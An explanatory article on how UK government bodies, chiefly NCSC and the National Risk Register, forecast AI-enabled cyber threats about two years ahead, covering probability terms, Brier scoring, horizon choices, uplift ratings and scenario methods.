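# Two-year government forecasts of AI threats: why the horizon is short and how reliable they are

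## What a government AI threat assessment says and how a forecast is scored

In a threat assessment, government analysts judge who may do harm, by what means and how soon. Governments have begun to publish such assessments about artificial intelligence (AI), usually looking about two years ahead. The clearest public series comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is the national technical authority for cyber security and part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC published its first AI assessment in January 2024, another in May 2025 and a third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026.

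In the May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". An attacker usually studies the target, gets into its network (often through a fraudulent email), spreads from the first machine to others and copies out data. NCSC expected skilled attackers to use AI for parts of this work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or rewriting malware quickly to avoid detection, but to stay involved themselves. This judgement appears in the body of the paper and is not one of the six key judgements, the headline conclusions that analysts put at the front of an assessment, normally with a term of likelihood.

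The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and intelligence assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. NCSC's analysts draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so outsiders cannot recheck all their evidence, but they can compare published judgements about the future with events. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, separates insight (explaining what has happened) from foresight (predicting what might happen next). NCSC's May 2025 paper contains both. Its judgement "unlikely to 2027" is foresight, which can in principle be scored against later events, unlike its insight that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI".

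### Threat, AI capability and risk

The May 2025 judgement is about attackers rather than AI systems. Intelligence analysts define a threat as an actor's intent to do harm combined with the capability and opportunity to do it, and NCSC's papers treat these elements separately. On intent, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. On opportunity, one of the May 2025 key judgements was that poor cyber security would give capable state-linked actors and criminals more chances to misuse AI, so an organisation that leaves known flaws unrepaired adds to the threat against itself even if no AI system improves.

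AI capability is a narrower term than threat and means what an AI system can do under test, regardless of who, if anyone, uses it. A model that breaks into a practice network in a laboratory has shown AI capability. It becomes part of a threat when someone who wants to attack has access to it, knows how to use it and finds a way into a target.

Uplift is the improvement in an actor's chance, speed or scale of success that comes from using AI, compared with what the same actor could do without it. NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, includes a table with separate rows for the intent, capability and expected uplift of three groups of attackers. NCSC expected less-skilled hackers and opportunistic criminals to gain "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and other deception, but none in spreading through a network once inside. It expected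 the most capable states to gain less in deception, but thought they were best placed to use AI in advanced operations because they already had the skills, data and money. An actor that gains a large uplift can therefore still be much less dangerous than one that gains little.

Risk combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. Two hospitals may face the same threat, from the same criminal gang with the same tools, but the one with tested backups is at lower risk. NCSC's "unlikely" is a judgement about what attackers will be able to do, not an estimate of the damage.

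### What "unlikely" means in numbers

When British intelligence analysts write "unlikely", they mean a specific range of probability. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sets standards for more than 1,700 government analysts, maintains the probability yardstick that defines this and similar terms. The US equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table below gives the British ranges from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and pairs each British term with the nearest American one.

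| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
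| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

NCSC put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks at roughly a quarter to a third, which is a good deal higher than many readers would guess from the word "unlikely" alone.

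The British scale has six gaps of about five points each, so about 30 of its 100 points have no term. An analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to choose the term above or below. The gaps are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy, according to Defence Intelligence. PHIA gives a similar reason for using words. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The scale also stops analysts from relying on "might" and "could", which imply a judgement without committing anyone to it.

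The American bands meet at their edges, and some are much wider than the British ones. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, more than twice the width of the British term. The British scale has no phrase for an even chance, so analysts must call an event either more or less likely than not. It is unclear how much the American numbers affect analysts' everyday work. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and argued that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five points. The directive requires less precision than that, since most of its bands are between 10 and 25 points wide.

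A fixed vocabulary only works if people repeat the terms exactly, and they often don't. In its May 2025 paper, NCSC wrote of "a risk" that AI developers would put early release ahead of security, but "a risk" is not a term on the yardstick. In the press notice for the same paper, NCSC wrote that developers would "almost certainly" do so, which means a probability of about 95% or more. In November 2026, the wording also varied for a judgement about attacks on critical national infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country (the government designates 13 sectors, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quoted NCSC as calling the use of AI-powered malware in such attacks by 2028 "highly likely". The summary by the trade association techUK, *NCSC Annual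 Review*, used "likely", which is one band lower. NCSC's own headline, in *Cyber chief*, was that the UK is "facing" such attacks within two years, and it gave no probability.

PHIA treats confidence separately from likelihood. Its confidence rating of high, moderate or low reflects how sound the basis of a judgement is, which depends on the information available, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and volatile the subject is. An analyst can call an event unlikely with low confidence, meaning that new information could easily shift the estimate. NCSC attached no confidence rating to its May 2025 judgement, but it did warn that the field was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely".

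### Deciding whether a forecast came true

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a stated test of whether the forecast event has happened. The American directive comes close to requiring one. ODNI tells analysts to reduce ambiguity by addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, because clear meaning lets others check accuracy later.

By that standard, the NCSC judgement is only partly scorable. NCSC did not define "fully automated", "end-to-end" or "advanced", so it is unclear whether an attack counts as fully automated if a person picks the victim and an AI system does everything else. The word "development" is also a problem. A researcher who builds such an attack in a laboratory has arguably developed one, and a state that builds one in secret has certainly developed one, but nobody would be able to record it. Whether the judgement has held therefore depends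 on how these terms are defined as well as on events. A usable criterion might be whether, before 1 January 2028, a government agency or established security company publicly documents an intrusion into a defended organisation in which an AI system carried out every stage after a single human instruction. Other people would choose different criteria, so forecasters need to set theirs beforehand.

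The May 2025 judgement looks ahead "to 2027", which could mean the start or the end of that year. In January 2024, NCSC used "to 2025" alongside "over the next two years", which fits only if the period ran to the end of 2025. A judgement's forecast horizon is the time from its publication to the date it looks ahead to. If "to 2027" works the same way as "to 2025", the May 2025 judgement has a horizon of nearly 32 months. If the period stops when 2027 begins, the horizon is just under 20 months.

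AI researchers also use the word "horizon" for a different quantity. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. It is a measurement rather than a prediction, and a system with a one-hour task horizon may finish its work in a few minutes. Extrapolating a task horizon into the future involves both quantities. For example, a one-hour task horizon with a doubling time of six months would double four times over a two-year forecast horizon, reaching 16 hours.

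Some judgements are also conditional. NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. If defenders improve their systems markedly, the condition fails and nobody can score the judgement as right or wrong.

### Scoring the forecast

Once the outcome is settled, the usual measure is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

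Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, somebody who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The middle of the range for "unlikely" is 30%. At that probability, this one forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if fully automated attacks arrive in time and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if they do not, where lower is better. The choice of 30% matters somewhat. If the attacks arrive in time, the score is 0.56 at 25%, the bottom of the British range, and 0.42 at 35%, the top.

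A score of 0.49 would not show that NCSC had judged badly. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and a forecaster whose 30% was exactly right would get that score whenever the event happened. The outcome would still be weak evidence about NCSC's judgement. If a rival had put the chance at 60%, twice NCSC's figure, an observer who began with equal trust in both should favour the rival by two to one after the event happened. Had NCSC called the event a "remote chance", at say 3%, the same outcome would favour the rival by 20 to one, because a single failure is much stronger evidence against a forecaster who claimed to be nearly sure.

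A large set of forecasts can be judged on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated analyst calls 30% likely will occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three of ten possible events occur. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 80% to the three events that occur and 10% to the seven that don't. This forecaster is imperfectly calibrated, since the 80% events happened every time, but gets a better (lower) score of about 0.02. A minister deciding what to prepare for would much rather have the second set of forecasts.

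Checking whether an agency's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. If "unlikely" means a 30% chance, 20 such judgements should produce six events on average, but anything from about two to ten would be unsurprising. An agency whose "unlikely" events happened 45% of the time would typically see nine, which is within that range. With 100 judgements, the expected range is roughly 21 to 39 events, so 45 would fall outside it.

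A forecaster's average score also depends on how easy the questions are. Five of the six key judgements of May 2025 contain the phrase "almost certain" or "almost certainly", including one that few people would have disputed, that AI will continue to make elements of cyber intrusion more effective. A forecaster who says 97% and turns out right scores 0.0009, so a long run of safe statements can produce an excellent average without much foresight. A fair test compares that average with the scores of other forecasters on the same questions, or with the score of a simple rule such as assuming that last year's trend continues.

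The judgements in an AI assessment are also not independent. NCSC's January 2024 paper assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to reshape society, over the following two years. A breakthrough would have undermined many of its judgements at once. Twenty judgements that share such an assumption provide less evidence about the forecaster's skill than twenty on unrelated subjects.

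## Why threat assessments usually look about two years ahead

The clearest official rule on how far ahead to assess a threat is in the National Risk Register, the British government's list of the most serious risks facing the country. Government departments estimate the chance of malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, over the next two years, and of non-malicious risks, such as floods, accidents and diseases, over the next five. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and uses the same method.

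The rule took this form in the 2023 register, which assessed malicious risks over two years and non-malicious risks over five. In 2021, the classified assessment used two years for all risks, according to the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that officials extended the period for non-malicious risks because they could assess them "with confidence over a longer timeframe". For some hazards this was a return to older practice, since the 2017 register had rated the likelihood of pandemic influenza over five years.

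The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the difference by stating that "malicious threats can change much more quickly". That reason doesn't show why two years suits these threats better than one or three.

The rule applies to the register and the classified assessment behind it. NCSC writes its AI papers separately, so it is an inference that NCSC looks about two years ahead for the same reason. The inference seems fair because the register also treats cyber attacks as a two-year risk and measures their likelihood on the same probability yardstick.

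### How the period affects the score

Departments score the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. They estimate the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event excluding very unlikely extremes, will happen at least once in the period. For a flood, they can use data and modelling. For an attack, they weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then use the yardstick to turn the result into a percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

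The register gives its top score to any risk with a chance above 25%, because every risk on the list is fairly improbable. An event that an intelligence analyst calls "unlikely", at about 25% to 35%, would therefore get the top score.

The Cabinet Office describes the malicious and non-malicious scores as comparable and plots them on one matrix, but they are chances over different lengths of time, which affects the comparison. The table below shows the yearly chance a risk needs to reach each band, assuming the chance is the same every year.

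| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance needed: malicious (two years) | Yearly chance needed: non-malicious (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

An attack has to be roughly two and a half times as likely as a flood in any given year to get the same score, because its likelihood is assessed over two years and the flood's over five. If both have a yearly chance of 2%, the attack has a chance of about 4% over two years and scores 3, while the flood has a chance of nearly 10% over five years and scores 4. A planner who compares them on the matrix without adjusting for the different periods will underrate the attack.

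### Testing the reasons for a short period

At least five reasons could explain why threat assessments stop at about two years: adversaries change their intentions, intelligence about plans goes out of date, analysts avoid claims they cannot source, the readers are planners with near-term budgets, and a new edition will soon replace the old one. The government has documented the changes in adversaries' intentions in general terms, and has partly documented analysts' avoidance of claims they cannot source. The other three reasons are inferences.

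In the register, the assessment period is five years for floods and two for terrorist attacks, even though the same readers use the same edition for both. A reason that applies equally to both risks can't explain that difference, but it might explain why neither period is 20 years.

The official reason passes this test because attackers may choose new targets when defences improve, whereas a river does not when a town builds a flood wall. But the government's phrase about threats changing quickly could refer to intent, capability or vulnerability, which may change at different speeds. For AI and cyber attacks, intent seems the steadiest of the three, since the NCSC expects attackers' goals to stay much the same. The official reason therefore still applies to AI, but mainly because attackers' capability may change, and measurement is needed to establish how far AI capability can change in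 two years.

Rapid change is also a reason to revise assessments often. If a threat can change within six months, a two-year estimate may be out of date with 18 months left. A shorter forecast period reduces the time an outdated estimate stays in use, but correcting the estimate still requires a new assessment.

The second reason, that intelligence on plans goes out of date quickly, is plausible. The Cabinet Office lists the intelligence and security agencies among the contributors to the classified assessment, and evidence about intent must include some knowledge of particular groups' plans. A group can call off an attack or change its target in a day, so if this were the main constraint, two years would be far too long. Other intelligence lasts much longer, such as evidence that a state has spent years training hackers and building the tools they need. This reason helps explain why the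 period for attacks is shorter than the period for floods, but it doesn't imply any particular number of years.

There is better evidence for part of the third reason. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that oversaw the classified assessment, defended the two-year period before the Lords committee. He said that analysts could describe a risk with more nuance over a shorter period, and that they were less certain which direction it would take over a longer one. The further claim that analysts avoid statements they cannot source is an inference about their incentives.

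The House of Lords committee's findings give that inference some support. It found that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly where no statistics exist, as with malicious risks. Analysts therefore have good reason to keep their claims modest. But that uncertainty is already present at two years, and shortening the period does not supply the missing statistics. The register already gives confidence ratings for its scores and shows the range of uncertainty as lines on its charts, so it could include a ten-year judgement marked as low confidence. Whether forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead is an empirical question.

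The fourth reason concerns the readers, although the documents show only who they are, not how they affect the period. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations. Many of them presumably have annual budgets and legal duties to keep plans current. But they also use five-year estimates for floods, so their needs cannot explain the shorter period for attacks. Some planners also need to look further ahead. For example, a water company that needs four years to replace its control systems has to know about threats that will exist when the new equipment is running.

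Officials did say that they limited the types of risk in the register to make it more usable for practitioners. Since the 2022 assessment, it has covered only "acute" risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. It leaves out "chronic" risks, which do gradual damage over years.

The fifth reason, the publishing cycle, closely fits the dates. From the first register in 2008 to the latest in July 2026, new editions came out every two years on average, one to three years apart. NCSC replaced its January 2024 assessment after 16 months and its May 2025 assessment after 18, both times before the forecast period had ended. A short forecast has little downside if a new one arrives before the old one expires. But the register also assesses hazards over five years, on the same publishing cycle, so frequent publication allows a short period without requiring one.

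The link between the assessment period and the publication schedule may also be weakening. The UK Government's (2026) progress report on its resilience plan describes "dynamically updating" its risk assessments, and the last two registers came out only a year apart. If officials revise their estimates whenever the evidence changes, they have less need to match the assessment period to the date of the next edition.

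### How other assessments set the period

None of these reasons requires a horizon of exactly two years, and governments have used others. The UK's first National Security Risk Assessment, in 2010, considered risks over both five and 20 years. Terrorism and cyber attacks were among its top priorities, so officials were then willing to consider malicious threats 20 years ahead.

Canada's practice is closer to NCSC's. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the Canadian signals intelligence agency, published its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* on 30 October 2024. If the years in the title mark its limits, it covered the next 26 months, which is within the 20 to 32 months of NCSC's May 2025 judgement. Two agencies that do similar work in allied countries use about the same horizon, though this could reflect a shared habit as easily as separate decisions that two years is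 best.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) used techniques from the national assessment in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), but looked five years ahead, in line with the rule for non-malicious risks. The UK Government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks in areas that include security, technology and biosecurity.

| Assessment | Period |
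|---|---|
| UK National Security Risk Assessment, 2010 | 5 and 20 years |
| UK National Risk Register, 2017 (pandemic influenza) | 5 years |
| UK National Security Risk Assessment, 2021 | 2 years for all risks |
| UK National Risk Register, 2023 onwards | 2 years malicious, 5 years non-malicious |
| CSE cyber threat assessment, October 2024 | To the end of 2026, about 26 months |
| NCSC AI assessment, May 2025 | To 2027, about 20 to 32 months |
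| UKHSA health assessment, 2025 | 5 years |
| UK chronic risks analysis, 2025 | Medium to long term |

The British figures have changed several times in 16 years, and the change of 2023 followed pressure from outside government.

### The case against two years

The House of Lords appointed its risk committee in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the committee reported in December 2021. Several witnesses criticised the two-year period. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris of Haringey complained that the assessment dealt with what was immediately foreseeable and missed long-term issues. Carina Fearnley said the short period hid hazards the country needed to prepare for.

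Longer forecasts are useful when a danger is rare but the preparations for it last a long time. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only a 2% chance of happening in the next two years, so preparing for it is easy to put off. Over 25 years, its chance is 22%. A government deciding whether to build a sea wall or how to design a new power grid needs the 25-year figure, because the structure will have to survive for decades. If governments ranked risks by their two-year chances, they would repeatedly put such projects behind more immediate concerns.

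The COVID-19 pandemic supports this argument less than it first appears to, because officials badly misjudged the impact of a new disease, and a longer period would not have corrected that error. In the 2017 register, they looked five years ahead and rated both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood. They considered a serious outbreak fairly probable, and one occurred within that period. But they expected a new infectious disease to kill up to 100 people, compared with up to 750,000 for influenza. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

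The committee also heard an objection that applies more directly to AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warned that assessors had a serious blind spot if they ignored how quickly an improbable risk could become probable. They called this speed the risk's "velocity" and wanted the government to assess it separately. Airmic, an association of corporate risk managers, asked for more frequent updates because businesses would otherwise compare themselves with a register that no longer matched their circumstances.

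Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening this year and the chance doubles every year. Its chance over two years is about 3%, which gives it a score of 3 on the register. Over five years its chance is 28%, enough for the maximum score of 5. A planner who sees only the two-year score will not learn that the danger is growing, and by the time the score rises there may be little time to prepare.

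The government's reason and the velocity objection both start from rapid change but reach opposite conclusions. Which is stronger depends on whether analysts know the direction of the change. Hargreaves defended the short period partly because the direction becomes less certain over time, which makes sense for a terrorist group that may grow, split or disappear. In May 2025, NCSC had hardly any doubt about the direction of change for AI in cyber attacks, though the amount was uncertain. In that situation, a two-year estimate should include at least a rough view of later years, even if analysts have only low confidence in it.

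Witnesses disagreed less about how to improve the assessments. The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, wanted a constantly updated "live" assessment. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed that officials should watch risks continuously but thought a regular deadline was still useful because it forced them to stop and act. Neither proposal determines how far ahead each update should look, but the committee concluded that a "blanket approach" of two years for every risk was inappropriate and would make assessments inaccurate.

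### What the government changed

In a January 2023 debate, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (House of Lords, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, said officials had once told its members that other governments saw the British assessment as a gold standard. The minister replied that the government had accepted nearly all the committee's recommendations in whole or in part. The minister could point to a new edition of the classified assessment, which outside experts had challenged much more heavily than before.

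The UK's Royal Academy of Engineering supplied some of that challenge. The Cabinet Office says the Academy and the Lords inquiry both informed its review of the method, which it calls the most substantial review since the assessment began. The review led to the five-year period for non-malicious risks and the decision to deal with chronic risks separately, although the government did not publish its analysis of chronic risks until July 2025.

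Extending the period for non-malicious risks to five years addresses the concerns of witnesses who worried about floods, pandemics and other hazards. It does much less for those who worried about fast-moving technology, because the period for malicious risks is still two years. Even when both periods were two years, Vallance warned the committee that the government's different methods for calculating the likelihood of malicious and non-malicious risks could skew planning and funding. Using different periods makes this problem worse, unless planners convert the scores before comparing them.

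AI contributes to both acute and chronic risks. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and put them within reach of less skilled people. Cyber attacks are acute risks, which are assessed over two years. The government classes the wider effects of AI as a chronic risk and assesses them by a separate method. In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) answered a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He replied that the existing register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the chronic risks analysis covered it too. He also pointed to a separate register of AI risks at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

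Neither the two-year score nor the chronic analysis is well suited to an AI-assisted attack that is improbable now but could become common in four years. The attack is too distant to affect the score much, and the chronic analysis was not designed for sudden events. The government has tried to connect the two by requiring departments to show, at each update, how chronic risks such as AI make acute events worse. That should help departments notice the danger, but the likelihood they publish for a malicious event still covers only two years.

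A second Lords committee examined national resilience in 2026. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, called the government complacent and criticised plans that treat each emergency in isolation when several could strike together. It also cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) first lists recommendations for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy and stronger local bodies. The Cabinet Office said it would review the committee's proposals, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. The three recommendations would change who prepares for emergencies and how their plans fit together, but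 not the two-year period for malicious threats.

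## How government bodies project AI capability and threat

To forecast what attackers will do within two years, government bodies mostly use expert judgement, combining intelligence with other knowledge. They also state assumptions, write scenarios and test AI models directly, but only expert judgement normally produces a probability that something will happen by a given date.

### Combining sources into a judgement

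In both January 2024 and November 2026, NCSC said it used a mix of classified, industry, academic and open sources. Its analysts also ask government, industry and international partners for expert advice. These sources miss different things. Intelligence may reveal what a particular group is planning, and academic work may show what an AI system can do in principle, but neither shows how many attackers will use the system. NCSC did not state which source supported which judgement in its May 2025 assessment, so readers can't tell whether a claim rests on secret intelligence or a published experiment.

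NCSC also has its own incident records. In the year to August 2026, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The paper adds that none of the AI use NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. This supports a forecast that AI will mainly speed up familiar methods. It is weaker evidence of how much attackers use AI, because an incident team only sees attacks that somebody noticed, and people can rarely tell whether a person or AI wrote a fraudulent email.

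In January 2024, NCSC assessed how AI would affect ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment. It observed that ransomware groups and others were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and judged that this trend would "almost certainly" continue (a probability of at least 95%). Because phishing often gives criminals their first access to a network, NCSC concluded that AI was "likely" (55% to 75%) to add to the global ransomware threat. It was more confident that criminals would keep using AI than that this would increase the threat.

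In May 2025, NCSC gave only a "remote chance", meaning up to about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. From this it inferred that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion" that were more vulnerable. The two probabilities are consistent, since 95% is what remains after subtracting 5%, but a lack of universal access does not by itself imply that a large proportion would be more vulnerable. If nine organisations in ten had good AI defences, access would not be universal, yet only a small proportion would be left behind.

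Agreement between sources can also mislead. If a security company, an allied agency and a newspaper all learned of an attack from the same investigation, their three reports contain little more evidence than one. Outside review is a partial remedy. NCSC Ireland, which is separate from its British namesake, studied reported incidents, threat intelligence and global trends for its *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025). It then sent its revised threat levels to people in the affected sectors and incorporated their feedback. These reviewers know their own systems well, although they may have reasons to want a higher or lower rating.

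NCSC Ireland assessed probability qualitatively, calling the likelihood of a successful attack directly on Ireland's critical infrastructure "relatively low", which could mean 2% or 20%. The British method uses similar inputs, but a reader who knows its probability yardstick can turn most of the conclusions into numbers.

### The logic of the uplift table

In its January 2024 uplift table, NCSC broke its overall judgement into 15 estimates of how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. It made one estimate for each of three groups of attackers at each of five stages of an attack. The groups were highly capable states, a middle group (other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised criminals), and novices such as opportunistic criminals. The stages were researching the target, deceiving people into giving access, making tools such as malware, moving through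 the network, and taking data out.

The scale, from lowest to highest, was "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". Readers can easily miss that "uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift".

The rating was based mainly on what AI did well and what the attackers lacked. AI could already summarise large amounts of data, so NCSC expected it to help all three groups pick out valuable files, and gave each "uplift" for taking data out. Moving through a network still depended on human expertise, so no group got more than "minimal uplift" for that.

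NCSC rated the effect of AI on toolmaking by highly capable states as a "realistic possibility of uplift". It thought AI could generate malware that escaped security filters, but only after training on good examples of exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. It saw a "realistic possibility" that these states had large enough collections of malware to do this. This is the only rating in the table with a likelihood term; the others give the size of an effect but not how sure the analysts were of it.

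The novices' rating for tools is harder to explain. NCSC gave them a "moderate uplift (from low base)" and the middle group only a "minimal uplift". Yet in the text it judged that any limited uplift in malware and exploit development would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. NCSC probably meant that novices would benefit from using tools other people make, since it expected the middle group to pass AI-enabled tools to them. But then the same row measures skill in making tools for one group and access to them for another.

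There is a smaller mismatch for the middle group. In the text, NCSC expected states and companies in this group to gain "moderate" uplift in deception and in extracting data over the next 18 months. In its two-year table, it rated both one step higher. NCSC may have expected faster gains in the last six months, or it may have used "moderate" more loosely in the text. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to choose which rating to use.

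The table would be hard to score anyway, because its ratings have no unit. Uplift in phishing could mean more victims per thousand emails, less time spent on each email, or more convincing messages to well-defended targets. Scoring any of these would require figures from early 2024 and early 2026, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. But attacks can also increase because more criminals take part or a war begins, so this test could confirm the forecast even if AI had made no difference.

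The ratings also describe how much AI helps attackers before defenders respond. NCSC expected AI-assisted defence to offset some of the effect, but wrote that more work was needed to establish how much. By May 2025, NCSC had dropped the table and described the groups in prose, so readers can't compare the two editions stage by stage. It still expected novices to gain "from a low base".

### Stating what the forecast assumes

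The January 2024 assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI meant that specialists in cyber attacks didn't have to predict the progress of AI research. They could start from roughly the technology they expected and ask what attackers would do with it. NCSC told readers to keep the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could affect the development of malware and of attacks on flaws that have no fix yet.

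An assumption of this kind turns each forecast into a conditional one. A reader who wants the overall probability of an attack has to add the missing part:

P(attack) = P(attack, given no breakthrough) × P(no breakthrough) + P(attack, given a breakthrough) × P(breakthrough)

Suppose analysts estimate that some attack has a 30% chance without a breakthrough, and the chance with one is 80%. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance, the overall probability of the attack is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 35%, which is still "unlikely" on the yardstick. If a breakthrough has a 25% chance, the overall probability rises to 42.5%, a "realistic possibility". NCSC gave no probability for a breakthrough, so a minister who took "unlikely" as the overall probability would have underestimated the danger by an unknown amount.

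Like other conditional judgements, these forecasts can be scored only if their condition holds, so someone has to decide whether a breakthrough has occurred. NCSC defines transformative AI by its impact on society, which works for a sudden leap such as artificial general intelligence. The definition works badly if AI improves through many ordinary releases, none of which looks like a breakthrough, until attackers have abilities that the analysts never considered. If a defender of the forecast then said the assumption had failed and a critic disagreed, the definition would not settle the argument.

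In May 2025, the NCSC left out the breakthrough assumption and warned instead that "Technical surprise is likely". It is unclear how to combine this warning with the other judgements, such as the one that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027".

NCSC attached no condition to the judgement, so the 30% figure is most naturally read as already allowing for surprises. Taking the chance of a surprise as 65%, the middle of the range for "likely", the analysts might have put the chance of the attacks at 20% without a surprise and 35% with one, which gives a weighted average of about 30%. The caveat then doesn't change the probability, but it does mean that the estimate may soon need revising. If the analysts instead reached 30% by imagining a future without surprises, and a surprise would raise the chance to 60%, the overall figure is nearly 50%.

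Dropping the assumption made the forecast more complete and easier to judge against events, because a breakthrough would no longer be a reason to set it aside. The warning of surprise partly reverses that gain. It gives neither a direction (a surprise could help defenders) nor a test for what counts as a surprise, so almost any important AI release would confirm it. It would be more useful to name the surprise that would change the judgement most and say by how much.

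### Describing several futures

Scenario writers avoid the problem by working through several assumptions at once. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures but does not estimate their likelihood, which was outside the project's scope. The office, which gives scientific advice to ministers and departments, worked with the science department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also gives a range for progress to 2030.

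The method dates from 2023, when the Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts to identify five factors that were both important and uncertain. It defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or contradictory ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The result was the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the government did not publish until April 2025. For the 2026 edition, officials kept the approach, split one factor in two to make six, scored each from 1 to 5 and rewrote all the evidence.

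The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the number of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is. In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates in one, but this doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. Officials had a good reason to add one of the five, Augmented Growth, because it gave a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, but its inclusion isn't evidence that it will happen.

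| AI progress by 2030 | Scenarios | Tasks AI systems can complete, by the time a skilled person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Days, in fields such as software and cyber security |
| Continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | A month or longer |
| Accelerates | Take-Off | Any length |

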